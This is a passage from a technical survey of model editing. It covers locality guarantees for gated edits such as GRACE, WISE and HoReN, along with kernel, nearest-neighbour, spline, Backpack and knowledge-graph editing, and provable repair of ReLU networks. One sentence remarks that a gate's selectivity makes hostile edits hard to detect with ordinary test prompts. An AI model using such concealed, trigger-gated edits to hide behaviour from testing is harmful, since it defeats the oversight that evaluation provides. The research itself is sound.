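| Model | Bound for one edit, Wikipedia | Bound for one edit, CounterFact | Measured for all 10,000, Wikipedia | Measured for all 10,000, CounterFact |
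|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0 | 0.08% |
| GPT-J | 0.22% | 0.27% | 0 | 0.02% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.05% | 0.48% | 0 | 0.06% |

At least 99.8% of the edits still worked with all of them in place. On varied text from the Pile dataset, 1,000 detectors never fired in Llama 3 8B or GPT-J, and their average firing rate in Mamba was 0.016%.

The square root in the last step of the proof accounts for much of the gap between the bound and the measurement. Suppose prompts fall evenly into 213,000 tight clusters. Two random prompts then share a cluster with probability one in 213,000, which corresponds to a dimension of 16.7. A detector placed on one cluster also fires on one in 213,000 prompts, but the theorem guarantees only a rate of at most one in 461, because the bound must also hold when the edited prompt lies in an unusually crowded part of the space.

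### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem bounds a single check of the detector, but a jet-pack checks every token. Each token counts as the end of a new prompt containing all the text so far, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens gives each edit 1,000 chances to misfire. At dimension 40, the total chance of a misfire is still at most 0.07%. At dimension 16.7, the bounds for the individual checks add up to more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound even for one edit.

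The dimension also has to be estimated from a sample. Twenty thousand prompts form about 200 million pairs. At dimension 16.7, roughly 900 of those pairs should be nearly parallel, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. At dimension 40, only one pair in 2.2 trillion would be, so the sample would almost certainly contain none, and the estimated dimension would be infinite. A sample would need about two million prompts to contain one such pair on average. A bound as small as 7 in 10 million is therefore hard to confirm from data, even though it is easy to calculate from an assumed dimension.

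For edits already in place, counting false firings directly can give a tighter bound. None of the 10,000 detectors fired on the Wikipedia sample. If its texts are independent draws, the detectors together fire on fewer than 0.016% of such texts, with 95% confidence. For GPT-J, that limit is less than a tenth of the rate the theorem allows for one edit. The theorem is more useful before anyone makes an edit, because it covers every possible edited prompt at once and shows which layers are suitable. Early layers tend to have low dimensions and weak guarantees. Sutton and colleagues found that edits worked best about halfway through the model, where the dimension was highest.

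A more serious limitation is that the bound is an average over D. In the table, Mamba's bound is almost ten times higher for CounterFact prompts than for Wikipedia text. Users of a model edited to know the current prime minister may ask about earlier prime ministers far more often than random Wikipedia text mentions them. A distribution of such questions would probably have a lower dimension. In the extreme case of one prompt repeated forever, the dimension is −1 and the bound is 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a prompt that someone has chosen because it triggers the gate. The gate's selectivity also makes hostile edits hard to detect, since ordinary test prompts almost never trigger them.

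Interference among edits is easier to rule out. The stored directions are finite in number, so an operator can compare every pair and remove or narrow any edit whose detector responds to another edit's prompt. This check is exact for the stored prompts and requires no assumption about how prompts are distributed.

### The cost in generality

A gate that responds only within 5.7° of the edited prompt may miss a reworded version of that prompt. Sutton and colleagues aim to correct one prompt at a time and did not measure generality.

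Three other teams tested GRACE on rewordings after about 1,000 edits. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 7B and zsRE questions, and *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) used Llama 3 8B and zsRE. Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and CounterFact for their comparison with FisherEdit, and scored all three measures leniently.

| GRACE, as tested by | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
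|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| Fang and colleagues | 99% | 2% | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | 22% | 26% | 78% |

In the first two tests, GRACE reproduced the stored answers but almost never gave them for reworded prompts. Longer sequences of edits explain only part of this problem, because Wang and colleagues found that even a single edit carried over to only 36% of rewordings. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports poor generality early in a sequence.

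In the third result, GRACE was slightly more local than AlphaEdit, but AlphaEdit's edits succeeded 99.8% of the time. GRACE's success rate was lower on the stored prompts than on rewordings, which suggests that the gate or its stored values were not working properly in that setup. The 78% may therefore be little more than the original model's score, but the comparison doesn't include an unedited model to check this against.

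Widening the gate improves generality but worsens locality. *SAKE* (2025), which gates changes to a model's internal vectors, shows this trade-off over 150 CounterFact edits. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that larger starting radii helped GRACE with rewordings but caused more interference. They used GRACE to correct a classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, after the rules for assigning topics had changed. It made 381 edits with 252 keys, so some keys covered more than one document, but accuracy on the original test documents fell from 99% to 81%. When they used GRACE on GPT-2 XL to correct false sentences in biographies written by a language model, almost every edit needed its own key, and the model's perplexity on ordinary web text didn't rise.

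The selectivity theorem weakens in the same way. When Sutton and colleagues raised θ from 0.005 to 0.05, the angle grew from 5.7° to about 18°. On prompts from the editing benchmarks, the bound for one edit then rose to roughly 10% or more in most layers of most models.

The gate in WISE chooses between one of the model's original weight matrices and an edited copy of it. It selects the copy when the two matrices' outputs differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is the smallest difference recorded for any edit, so one edit with a small difference lowers it for every input. The original matrix is unchanged, but this protects an input only when the gate selects that matrix. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE gave the new answer to 72% of rewordings and had a locality of 100% on zsRE. But its locality on Llama 3 8B was only 10% under the stricter scoring of whole answers.

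Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, object that methods of this kind slow the model down and handle large numbers of edits poorly. The slowdown can be modest. With GRACE, a small T5 model took 1.32 times as long to answer, and the ratio stayed the same as the number of keys grew to about 4,500.

HoReN answers the objection about scale, at least on zsRE. It starts from GRACE's design but compares directions instead of distances, which raised generality from 7% to 33% on Llama 3.1 8B. It then moves each new vector a small step towards the stored keys it most resembles before applying the gate, which raised generality to 93%. Locality stayed at 99%, and after 50,000 edits all three scores were still above 89%. The size of the step matters because, as Fang and colleagues prove, repeating the standard version makes any vector converge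 to a weighted average of the stored keys, even if the input is unrelated to any edit.

Fang and colleagues also tested HoReN on WikiBigEdit, whose protected questions share subjects and relations with the edits. Generality was about 76%, and locality fell to between 63% and 68%. They attribute this to the more complicated wording of the prompts. Some protected questions may also lie closer to an edit than the edit's own rewordings do, in which case no threshold could separate the two groups. HoReN's locality was still much higher than AlphaEdit's, which was between 17% and 27% on the same questions.

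## In which models can an edit's reach be calculated exactly?

When a gate fires, the correction still passes through the rest of the network, where its effect is hard to predict. But in a few kinds of model, a short formula gives the change in output at every input, including inputs the edit was not meant to affect. Most of these models are much simpler than a transformer, but some of the same ideas also work inside language models.

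### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression predicts a number for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, measures the similarity. Let K be the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, k(x, X) the row of similarities between x and each training input, and y the list of training labels. The prediction is

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y,

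where a larger λ makes the model fit the labels less closely. Since the labels appear only as a factor at the end, changing label i by Δy changes the prediction by

f′(x) − f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹eᵢ Δy,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This is exactly what retraining on the corrected label would give, provided the kernel and λ stay the same.

Suppose the inputs are numbers, the kernel is 2^(−(a−b)²), and the two training inputs are 0 and 1. Their similarity is 0.5. With λ = 0, the first column of K⁻¹ is (4/3, −2/3), so raising the label at 0 by 1 changes the prediction at x by

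(4/3)·k(x, 0) − (2/3)·k(x, 1).

At x = 0.5, both similarities are about 0.84 and the prediction rises by 0.56. At x = 2, the similarities are 0.0625 and 0.5, and the prediction falls by 0.25. The prediction at 2 moves noticeably in the wrong direction, even though 2 has little in common with the edited input. This happens because the curve has to keep its old value at 1, so raising it on one side of that point lowers it on the other.

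With λ = 0, the prediction at every other training input stays exactly the same. This no longer holds when λ is positive. With λ = 1, for example, the same edit raises the prediction at 0 by only 0.47 and also raises the prediction at 1 by 0.13.

Ordinary linear regression is also linear in its labels, and so is gradient boosting with squared error, as long as the decision trees keep their splits (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026, *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*).

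### When the effect fades with distance

For an edit's effect to stay near the edited input, the weights (K + λI)⁻¹eᵢ have to decay with distance from that input, as well as the kernel. If x is far from all the training inputs, every entry of k(x, X) is small and so is the change. But if x is far from the edited input and close to other training inputs, as 2 is close to 1 in the example, the kernel's decay alone does not guarantee a small change.

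Harbrecht, Kempf and Multerer (2024), in *On Quasi-Localized Dual Pairs in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give a new proof that they do for certain Matérn kernels, a family of smooth, decaying similarity functions. With λ = 0 and training inputs spread fairly evenly over a region,

|f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ C · exp(−μ‖x − xᵢ‖ / h) · |Δy|.

C and μ are positive constants, and h is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest training input. For some other kernels, mathematicians have proved only a slower decay. *Polyharmonic and Related Kernels on Manifolds* (2010) gives one such result, but conjectures that on odd-dimensional spheres the true decay is faster than the proof shows.

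The edit fades over a distance proportional to h, so a tight bound needs densely packed data. In d dimensions, halving h takes about 2^d times as many training inputs, which is a factor of 4 in two dimensions and about a million in 20. The internal vectors of language models have thousands of dimensions. Harbrecht and colleagues run their experiments in two and three dimensions.

### Stored neighbours

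A nearest-neighbour model stores its training examples and predicts from the k examples closest to the new input. Changing one stored label affects only the inputs that have this example among their k nearest. (GRACE's keys work similarly, with a radius added.)

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, brought this idea to language models. Their kNN-LM runs a trained model over a large collection of text. For each token, it stores the internal vector for the preceding text as a key and the token itself as the value. To continue a new text, it retrieves the 1,024 closest keys and gives each a weight that falls with distance. The weights sum to 1, and adding them up by token gives a distribution p_kNN, which it mixes with the model's own prediction:

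p(y | x) = 0.25 · p_kNN(y | x) + 0.75 · p_LM(y | x).

The share of 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia text. Suppose an editor changes the value of one entry from "May" to "Johnson", and each name is a single token. If the entry has weight w for some text, the probability of "Johnson" rises by 0.25w, the probability of "May" falls by 0.25w, and all other probabilities stay the same. If kNN-LM doesn't retrieve the entry, no probabilities change. This holds even though the search is approximate and compresses the keys, because changing a value doesn't change the keys.

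No change to the datastore, however large, can move a next-token probability by more than 0.25. This guarantees locality for every input, but it also limits what an edit can achieve. If the original model gives "May" a probability of 90%, the mixture gives it at least 67.5% whatever the datastore contains. A fact may also appear in thousands of entries, in which case correcting one has little effect.

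kNN-LM doesn't lose accuracy in exchange. On the WikiText-103 benchmark, the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a datastore of about 3 billion, also beat a model trained on all 3 billion, with a perplexity of 13.73 against 15.17. The cost is in storage and search. At 64 bytes per compressed key, the larger datastore needs over 180 gigabytes for its keys alone.

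### Splines, alone and stacked

A spline is a curve that joins polynomial pieces at points known as knots. One way to write it is

f(x) = Σ cᵢBᵢ(x),

where each Bᵢ is a fixed bump and the coefficients cᵢ set the heights. A cubic bump is nonzero on exactly four neighbouring intervals between knots, so changing cᵢ by Δ changes f(x) by Δ·Bᵢ(x) there and by nothing anywhere else. With knots at the whole numbers, the bump centred on 5 runs from 3 to 7. Its height is 2/3 at 5 and 1/6 at 4 and 6. To raise f(5) by 1, an editor has to raise the coefficient by 1.5, which also raises f(4) and f(6) by 0.25.

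The simplest extension to several input coordinates adds up one spline per coordinate. *KASAM* (2022) proposes such a model and claims guaranteed robustness against forgetting. But changing one coefficient now affects every input whose value in that coordinate falls within the coefficient's four intervals, whatever the other coordinates are. With ten intervals per coordinate and evenly spread inputs, that can be 40% of all inputs. Multiplying splines together would confine the change in every coordinate, but each coordinate then multiplies the number of coefficients by 13, so ten coordinates need 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion.

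Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) put a learnable spline on every connection and stack the layers. A spline in the second layer receives a number z computed by the first layer, and changing one of the spline's coefficients affects every input for which z falls in one of four intervals. If z = x², an edit around z = 9 meant for x = 3 also changes the output at x = −3. If z = x₁ + x₂, the edit affects a diagonal strip across the whole input space. We can still calculate whether a given input is affected, but two affected inputs may have nothing obvious in common. KANs usually also add a smooth base function to each spline, and changing that function's weight can affect almost every input.

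*KAN* (2024), which introduced these networks, showed that they avoid forgetting in a one-dimensional toy problem, but noted that it is unclear how to define locality in high dimensions. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Rahman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that later training leaves an earlier task untouched if no spline is active on both tasks, and that otherwise forgetting is at most proportional to the overlap. In its experiments with image classifiers, KANs forgot less than ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 but more on the harder Tiny-ImageNet.

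Rahman and colleagues also edited facts in Llama 2 7B, using small added modules built from either KANs or ordinary matrices. After five rounds of five CounterFact edits, the smaller KAN modules retained 57% of the earlier edits and the ordinary ones 66%. On zsRE, the KAN modules retained 60% and the ordinary ones 57%, and KANs did better in many of the other settings. But the KAN modules had about ten times as many trainable parameters, and neither design came close to exact retention.

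Another theorem is meant to explain why forgetting grows with the dimension of the data. Its bound is proportional to r^(dᵢ+dⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the dimensions of the two tasks and r is the size of a spline's active region. If r is below 1, this expression shrinks as the dimensions grow, whereas forgetting increased in the experiments.

### Word senses that add up

Backpack language models confine an edit to particular words. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give every token in the vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which do not depend on context. A transformer reads the whole text but only decides how much weight each sense gets. The model adds up the weighted senses and converts the sum into logits, the scores that determine the probabilities of the next token:

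logit of y = Σ αⱼₛ · (E_y · C(xⱼ)ₛ), summed over all positions j and senses s.

C(xⱼ)ₛ is sense s of the token at position j, αⱼₛ is its weight, and E_y is the output vector for the token y. If an editor adds a vector δ to one sense of one word and leaves the rest of the model alone, then

change in the logit of y = a · (E_y · δ),

where a is the total weight of that sense over all occurrences of the word. The weights for each sense are never negative and sum to 1 over the text, so a lies between 0 and 1. No text can change the logit of y by more than |E_y · δ|, and a text without the word doesn't change it at all. The bound needs no Lipschitz constants, because the edit doesn't touch the transformer that computes the weights.

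However, the guarantee only confines an edit to texts that contain a given word, and a fact usually applies to fewer texts than that. An edit that pushes a sense of "UK" towards "Johnson" raises the logit of "Johnson" in every text that gives this sense some weight, probably including "Who was the UK prime minister in 2018?", where the correct answer is Theresa May.

Hewitt and colleagues tried a factual edit by replacing the direction for "Apple" in the senses of "MacBook" with the one for "HP". The model then wrote about HP when prompted with "MacBook", but they show only a few samples. They measured a second edit more carefully. For many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", one sense carried a gender stereotype. Before the edit, the likelier of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Setting that sense to zero lowered the ratio to 2.88, and tuning the reduction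 for each job lowered it to 2.16.

The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters and predicted text about as well as a transformer with 124 million, but it scored lower on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues did not train larger models and say it is uncertain whether the design would scale.

A follow-up, *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024), automated the choice of senses. Its method adjusts about 10 of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors for each example of the desired behaviour. When edits were allowed to raise the model's loss on general text by at most 0.001%, the method improved success rates by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 0.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. With looser limits, it sometimes applied an edit too widely. Another difficulty is that some senses belong to word fragments. To teach the model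 the capital of Nauru, the method changed senses of "aur", which may occur in other words.

The same paper also uses a Backpack to edit GPT-J. It subtracts the unedited Backpack's log-probabilities from the edited one's, multiplies the difference by a factor β, and adds the result to GPT-J's log-probabilities. Both Backpacks give their senses the same weights, so everything except the edited senses cancels. GPT-J's logits therefore change by β times the amount in the formula above (up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities), and its predictions stay the same for any text without the edited tokens. This means an edit's reach can be calculated even for an ordinary transformer. Under the strictest limit on loss, this method raised success rates by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the best direct fine-tuning of GPT-J. Under the loosest limit, direct fine-tuning raised them more,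 by 11.5 points compared with 8.3.

A larger additive model now exists. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, which splits its final internal vector h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

The known concepts are over 33,000 topics, tones and other features with human-readable labels. Each contributes its own vector multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The output step is linear, so each concept's contribution to each logit can be calculated exactly. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, which suggests that an additive output need not reduce capability much.

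The effect of editing a concept vector depends on how the model handles the residual, which is whatever the concepts leave over. If the model recomputes the residual after the edit, the new residual cancels the edit completely. If the residual keeps its old value, the change in a logit is again an activation times a fixed number. But the activations come from a sigmoid, which is never exactly zero, so every text changes at least slightly. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), interventions on Steerling also inject concept vectors into early layers, where the exact formula doesn't apply.

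### Exact scores and displaced answers

Knowing every change in a model's scores doesn't mean that its answers are safe. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers*, show this with knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts such as "Marie Curie, occupation, chemist" by giving each entity and relation a vector. In DistMult, one of these models, the score of a fact is

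s(h, r, t) = Σ hᵢrᵢtᵢ,

where h, r and t are the vectors for Curie, occupation and chemist. To answer a question about Curie's occupation, the model ranks all entities by score and returns the top ten. If chemist ranks too low, direct promotion adds to its vector the smallest δ that lifts it into the top ten. The change in any other score that involves chemist follows from the same formula.

Lai and colleagues counted an edit as damaging if it pushed a known correct answer out of the top ten. They checked three groups of facts: those that use the edited vector in the same role, the other correct answers to the edited question, and correct answers to any question with the same relation. The table shows how many of 300 DistMult edits caused damage in each group.

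| Method | Same edited vector | Same question | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | 0 | 243 | 262 |
| Closed-form demotion | 25 | 14 | 11 |

Direct promotion can displace correct answers, even though a test based only on shared parameters would give it a perfect score. Suppose physicist, another of Curie's occupations, is in tenth place. When chemist moves above it, physicist drops to eleventh and disappears from the answer, although its score hasn't changed. Chemist's new vector also affects its score in every other question about occupations, so chemist can rise for Einstein and displace a correct answer there.

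Closed-form demotion leaves chemist's vector alone and changes Curie's. It picks enough higher-ranked candidates that are not known to be correct, and asks for each of them to fall just below chemist while chemist's score stays the same. If a_b is the vector of sensitivities of candidate b's score to a change in Curie's vector, the method chooses the δ that minimises

Σ (a_b · δ − (s_chemist − s_b − ε))² + (a_chemist · δ)²,

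where the sum runs over the chosen candidates and ε is a tiny margin. Correct answers are rarely displaced, because the method makes room by moving presumed wrong ones, and the occupations of other people don't depend on Curie's vector. Her birthplace and other facts about her do, which explains why the damage now appears in the first column.

In a larger test with 1,000 edits, demotion put the target in the top ten only 20% of the time, and never when it started below rank 100. One vector often can't satisfy so many requests at once. Still, 90% of the successful edits caused no damage among facts with the same relation, compared with 23% for direct promotion, so the low damage isn't just due to failed edits. The low damage does depend on knowing the correct answers. When Lai and colleagues let the method demote known correct answers too, it succeeded 60% of the time, but the share of all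 edits without damage fell from 92% to 19%.

A null-space edit that kept the score for "chemist" exactly the same on the protected questions caused no damage but succeeded in only 1.4% of cases. For 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts, those facts left no free direction in the model's 256 dimensions.

Language models have the same problem whenever only the top answer matters. A Backpack edit that raises the logit of "Johnson" can push it above the correct answer, even if the correct answer's logit hasn't changed. To prove this can't happen, we have to compare the largest possible change with the gap between the leading answers.

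### Frozen features under a linear head

Kernel ridge regression is hard to use at the scale of a language model. With a million training inputs, the kernel matrix K has a trillion entries and takes 8 terabytes in double precision. The method also needs a kernel that measures how similar two texts are, and the best such kernels usually come from a trained network. One compromise is to freeze the network and edit only its final linear layer.

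Let φ(x) be the final vector that the frozen network produces for a text x, and let W be the matrix that turns it into logits. Changing W by ΔW changes the logits by exactly ΔW φ(x). If the norm of φ(x) never exceeds R, which a normalisation step can ensure, the norm of the change is at most ‖ΔW‖ · R for every possible text. If W is fitted by ridge regression, the kernel formula also holds, with k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′).

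The compromise has no distance-based bound, because its kernel need not decay with distance. Edits can interfere, as they do between overlapping keys, even when two texts look very different to a reader. As with null-space edits, exact protection also becomes impossible once the vectors of the protected texts span the whole space.

Replacing the linear head with splines may not restore locality. *KAC* (2025) found that an ordinary spline layer made image classifiers forget more, apparently because single splines fit high-dimensional features poorly. *KAN-CL* (Cheon, 2026) protects individual spline coefficients in the head and separately penalizes changes to the network below it. The network below needs some such protection because changing φ also changes which inputs reach a given part of the head.

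If the whole network retrains on an edited label, the exact formula becomes a first-order approximation. Geertsema and Geertsema calculate this approximation from the gradients and curvature of the training loss, and compare it with actual retraining from the old weights. The approximation explained at least 99% of the variance in how predictions changed for small networks on three tabular datasets, and 92% for a classifier of handwritten digits. In a model of Californian house prices, they raised the labels of the most expensive areas, where prices are capped at about $500,000 in the data. The approximation explained almost all of the variation for an increase of 5%, and 98% for an increase of 50%. However, the theory shows only that the error becomes negligible for small enough changes, and doesn't bound the error for a change of any particular size.

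## What can be proved about repairs to ReLU networks?

A network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU acts as a linear model on each piece of its input space, so calculations that are exact for linear models are also exact for the network within each piece. Researchers use this to "repair" networks, which means editing a network until it provably meets a specification, such as a limit on its output over a given set of inputs.

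A proof about a repair may show that the repair works on its target inputs or that it changes nothing else. Only the second kind is a locality guarantee, so the word "provable" can mislead. Most repair methods come with a proof that the repair works, but its side effects are measured on test data, as they are for edits to language models.

### Linear regions

For any input, some of a network's ReLU neurons are on, meaning they output a positive number, and the others output zero. Inputs that turn on exactly the same neurons form a linear region. Inside it, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The condition for each neuron to stay on or off is a linear inequality, so the region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

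Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂).

The specification says that the output must stay between 0 and 2. Where both neurons are on, f = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Call this region A. It has four corners:

| Corner of A | (0.2, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
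|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

A linear function on a polytope takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so these four values are enough to prove that the output lies between 0 and 3 at all of the infinitely many points in A. We can also see from them that the network breaks the limit near (1, 1). For example, the output at (0.9, 0.9) is 2.6. The other three regions meet the specification.

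### Proving that a repair works

Changing a weight in a ReLU network changes the linear function inside each region of its input space and moves the borders between regions. The output at a given input can therefore change slope abruptly as the weight changes, which makes it hard to search for a repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) separate the two effects in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, PRDNN, runs two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and is used only to determine which neurons are on. The other computes the output with the edited weights, but its neurons switch on and off with those of the first.

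The borders now stay where they were, and the output depends linearly on the weights of any single layer of the edited copy. PRDNN finds the smallest change to that layer that meets the specification by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves linear programs quickly. If the program has no solution, PRDNN cannot meet the specification by editing that layer.

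This proof does not limit how much a repair changes the output at other inputs, as the paper's small example shows. The original network computes −x for inputs from 0 to 1 and stays at −1 from 1 to 2. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The smallest repair changes two weights and gives exactly −0.8 and −0.2 at those inputs, but it also changes the output at almost every other input from 0 to 2. The repaired network computes −1.6x up to x = 1, where the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. At x = 2, the repair changes the output from −1 to 0.07.

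So PRDNN proves that the repair works and that no smaller change to the layer would do, but it sets no limit on side effects. Even a small change in the weights can change the function a lot. Fu and Li checked an earlier solver-based method that also minimises the weight change. The method removed watermarks, which are answers planted in a network to prove ownership, from a classifier of handwritten digits. Removing 100 of them reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 5.1%.

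PRDNN works with all the usual activation functions when it repairs a network on a finite list of inputs. If the activation functions are piecewise linear, it can also repair the network on a whole polytope of inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear digit and a foggy one. This requires finding the corners of every linear region that the polytope crosses, which is practical only in one or two dimensions.

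*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids the second copy. Its method, APRNN, changes the weights of an ordinary network but adds constraints that force all corners of the target polytope into the same linear region. The network is then linear on the whole polytope, so fixing the corners fixes every point between them. Without these constraints, points between the fixed corners can still be wrong. In one toy repair, the outputs at 1.5 and 3 are within the limit of 0.4, but the output at 2 is 0.53.

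Tao and colleagues applied APRNN to a network with 13,350 parameters from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They divided the inputs covered by five safety properties into 27,600 small polytopes. In 102 seconds, APRNN found weights with which the network provably satisfies all five properties at every one of those inputs. This doesn't prove that the advice stayed the same wherever it was already safe, because a safety property may allow more than one output.

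A narrower repair of the same network covered only 24 small boxes. The proof that the repair worked on those boxes is correct, but of 284 million test points that had been safe before the repair, 0.60% (about 1.7 million) violated a safety property afterwards.

APRNN can handle much larger networks if the target is a list of inputs. It repaired ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million parameters, on 50 misclassified images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.3 points. High-dimensional polytopes are harder, because a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. A repair in 16 dimensions, with 65,536 corners, took 3.7 hours, and a box around a small image of 784 pixels has 2^784 corners.

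PREPARED, a 2024 method, doesn't need the corners. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, bound the output with formulas that contain the unknown new weights. Suppose an input x lies between 1 and 2 and the network multiplies it by a weight w. The largest possible product is 2w if w is positive and w if it is negative. Any number u that satisfies

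u ≥ w and u ≥ 2w

is therefore an upper bound, whatever value w ends up with. PREPARED carries such bounds through the layers and solves a linear program for weights that keep the output bounds within the specification. The bounds can be looser than the true range, so the method may miss a repair that exists, but any repair it finds comes with a proof.

PREPARED found a provable repair for all 423 problems from a 2022 competition in verifying neural networks, taking at most 45 seconds on each. These benchmarks have no test data, so Tao and Thakur could not measure how the repairs affected accuracy. On an image classifier with 17.2 million parameters, the method guaranteed the right answer throughout a small box around each of 50 foggy images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.2% to 75.3%.

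They also edited BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to classify the sentiment of 66 sentences correctly even if the vectors that represent a sentence change slightly. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%. The proof covers a box that extends 0.0001 in each direction around a sentence's vectors. The box contains infinitely many vectors, but probably none that represent another sentence.

An editor could also prove some locality by adding protected inputs to the specification. Tao and Thakur did something similar when they tested PREPARED on 66 networks. They required each edited network to satisfy all of its listed properties, including those it had satisfied before the edit, and PREPARED succeeded in 62 cases. If a network labels every image in some box as an "8", the specification can require the edited network to do the same. The proof that the repair works then also covers that box, but it guarantees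 only the label, and only for boxes listed in the specification. Each extra requirement also makes it more likely that the linear program has no solution.

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) extends this line of work to language models with more than a billion parameters. Its method, ProGrad, constrains a network's gradients, which describe how its output responds to small changes in the input. Tao and Thakur edited Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B so that their scores for each word's contribution to an answer came close to a larger model's. The edited models met the constraint on all 100 or 200 sentences in each experiment.

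That guarantee covers only the gradients for the listed sentences, not the answers. For everything else, Tao and Thakur measured performance on a sentiment classification test, where accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +2.3 points. This is reassuring for that task but gives no bound for other text.

### REASSURE's patch

REASSURE, a repair method by Fu and Li, comes with a proven guarantee about side effects. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network h, so that the repaired network is f′ = f + h. The added network should equal a chosen correction inside the faulty region and zero elsewhere.

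Inside A, the correction is an affine patch, which is a linear function plus a constant, p(x) = c·x + d. Solving a linear program gives the c and d that minimize the largest value of |p| on A while ensuring that f + p meets the specification there.

For the example, Fu and Li give p = −x₁/2 − x₂/2. At (0.9, 0.9), this lowers the output from 2.6 to 1.7, as intended. But at the corner (0.2, 0.4), it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which breaks the lower limit. The patch

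p = 1/2 − x₁/2 − x₂

meets both limits. The outputs at the four corners become 0, 2, 2 and 0.75, and the largest correction is still 1. At (0.9, 0.9), the output is now 1.75.

*The support network.* Suppose m inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ describe the region. For each of them, the network computes

s(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt), with t = bᵢ − aᵢ·x.

If x satisfies the inequality, s is 1. If x violates it by 1/γ or more, s is 0, and in between s follows a straight line with slope γ. The support network combines the results into

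g(x) = ReLU( Σ s(bᵢ − aᵢ·x) − m + 1 ),

which is 1 everywhere in the region and 0 as soon as x violates any inequality by at least 1/γ.

*The combined patch.* Let K be at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input space. Then

h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K).

Inside the region, g = 1, so the terms with K cancel and h = ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) = p. Where g = 0, neither ReLU has a positive input, so h = 0. Where g is between 0 and 1, h is the correction p moved towards zero by K(1 − g), stopping at zero. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with a continuous output.

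### The strip around the region

A continuous correction can't drop abruptly to zero at the region's border, so REASSURE changes some outputs just outside the region. In the example with the corrected patch, γ = 10 and K = 1, the point (0.48, 1) lies slightly outside A, and its original output of 1.48 was within the limits. There g = 0.6 and p = −0.74, so h = −0.34 and the output falls to 1.14. The new output is still within the limits, but the change is a side effect. At (0.45, 1), the output is unchanged.

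Fu and Li's theorem on limited side effects says that there is some number Γ such that, for every slope γ ≥ Γ,

- every linear region that doesn't touch the repaired one keeps exactly the same outputs;
- every region that touches it and met the specification before the repair still meets it.

For the regions that don't touch A, this is the strongest form of locality guarantee, because the output doesn't change at any input in them. A network has finitely many linear regions, so all those that don't touch A are at least some positive distance away from it. As γ grows, the strip around A narrows until it can't reach any of them. Regions that touch A get much weaker protection, because their outputs may change as long as they still meet the specification. In the example, all four regions meet at the corner (0.2, 0.4), so none of them gets the stronger guarantee.

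The theorem guarantees that a large enough slope γ exists, but Fu and Li leave a lower bound for it to future work, so choosing γ = 10 doesn't by itself establish that the theorem applies. For any positive slope, however, the construction ensures that if an input violates at least one of the region's inequalities by 1/γ or more, then g = 0 and the output is unchanged. Anyone can check this condition for a given input, or for a whole protected polytope with a linear program, without knowing Γ.

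A steep slope also has a drawback, because it makes the output change sharply over a short distance. Along the top edge of the example, the correction shrinks from 0.75 to zero as x₁ falls from 0.5 to about 0.46. With γ = 100, this would happen over about a tenth of that distance.

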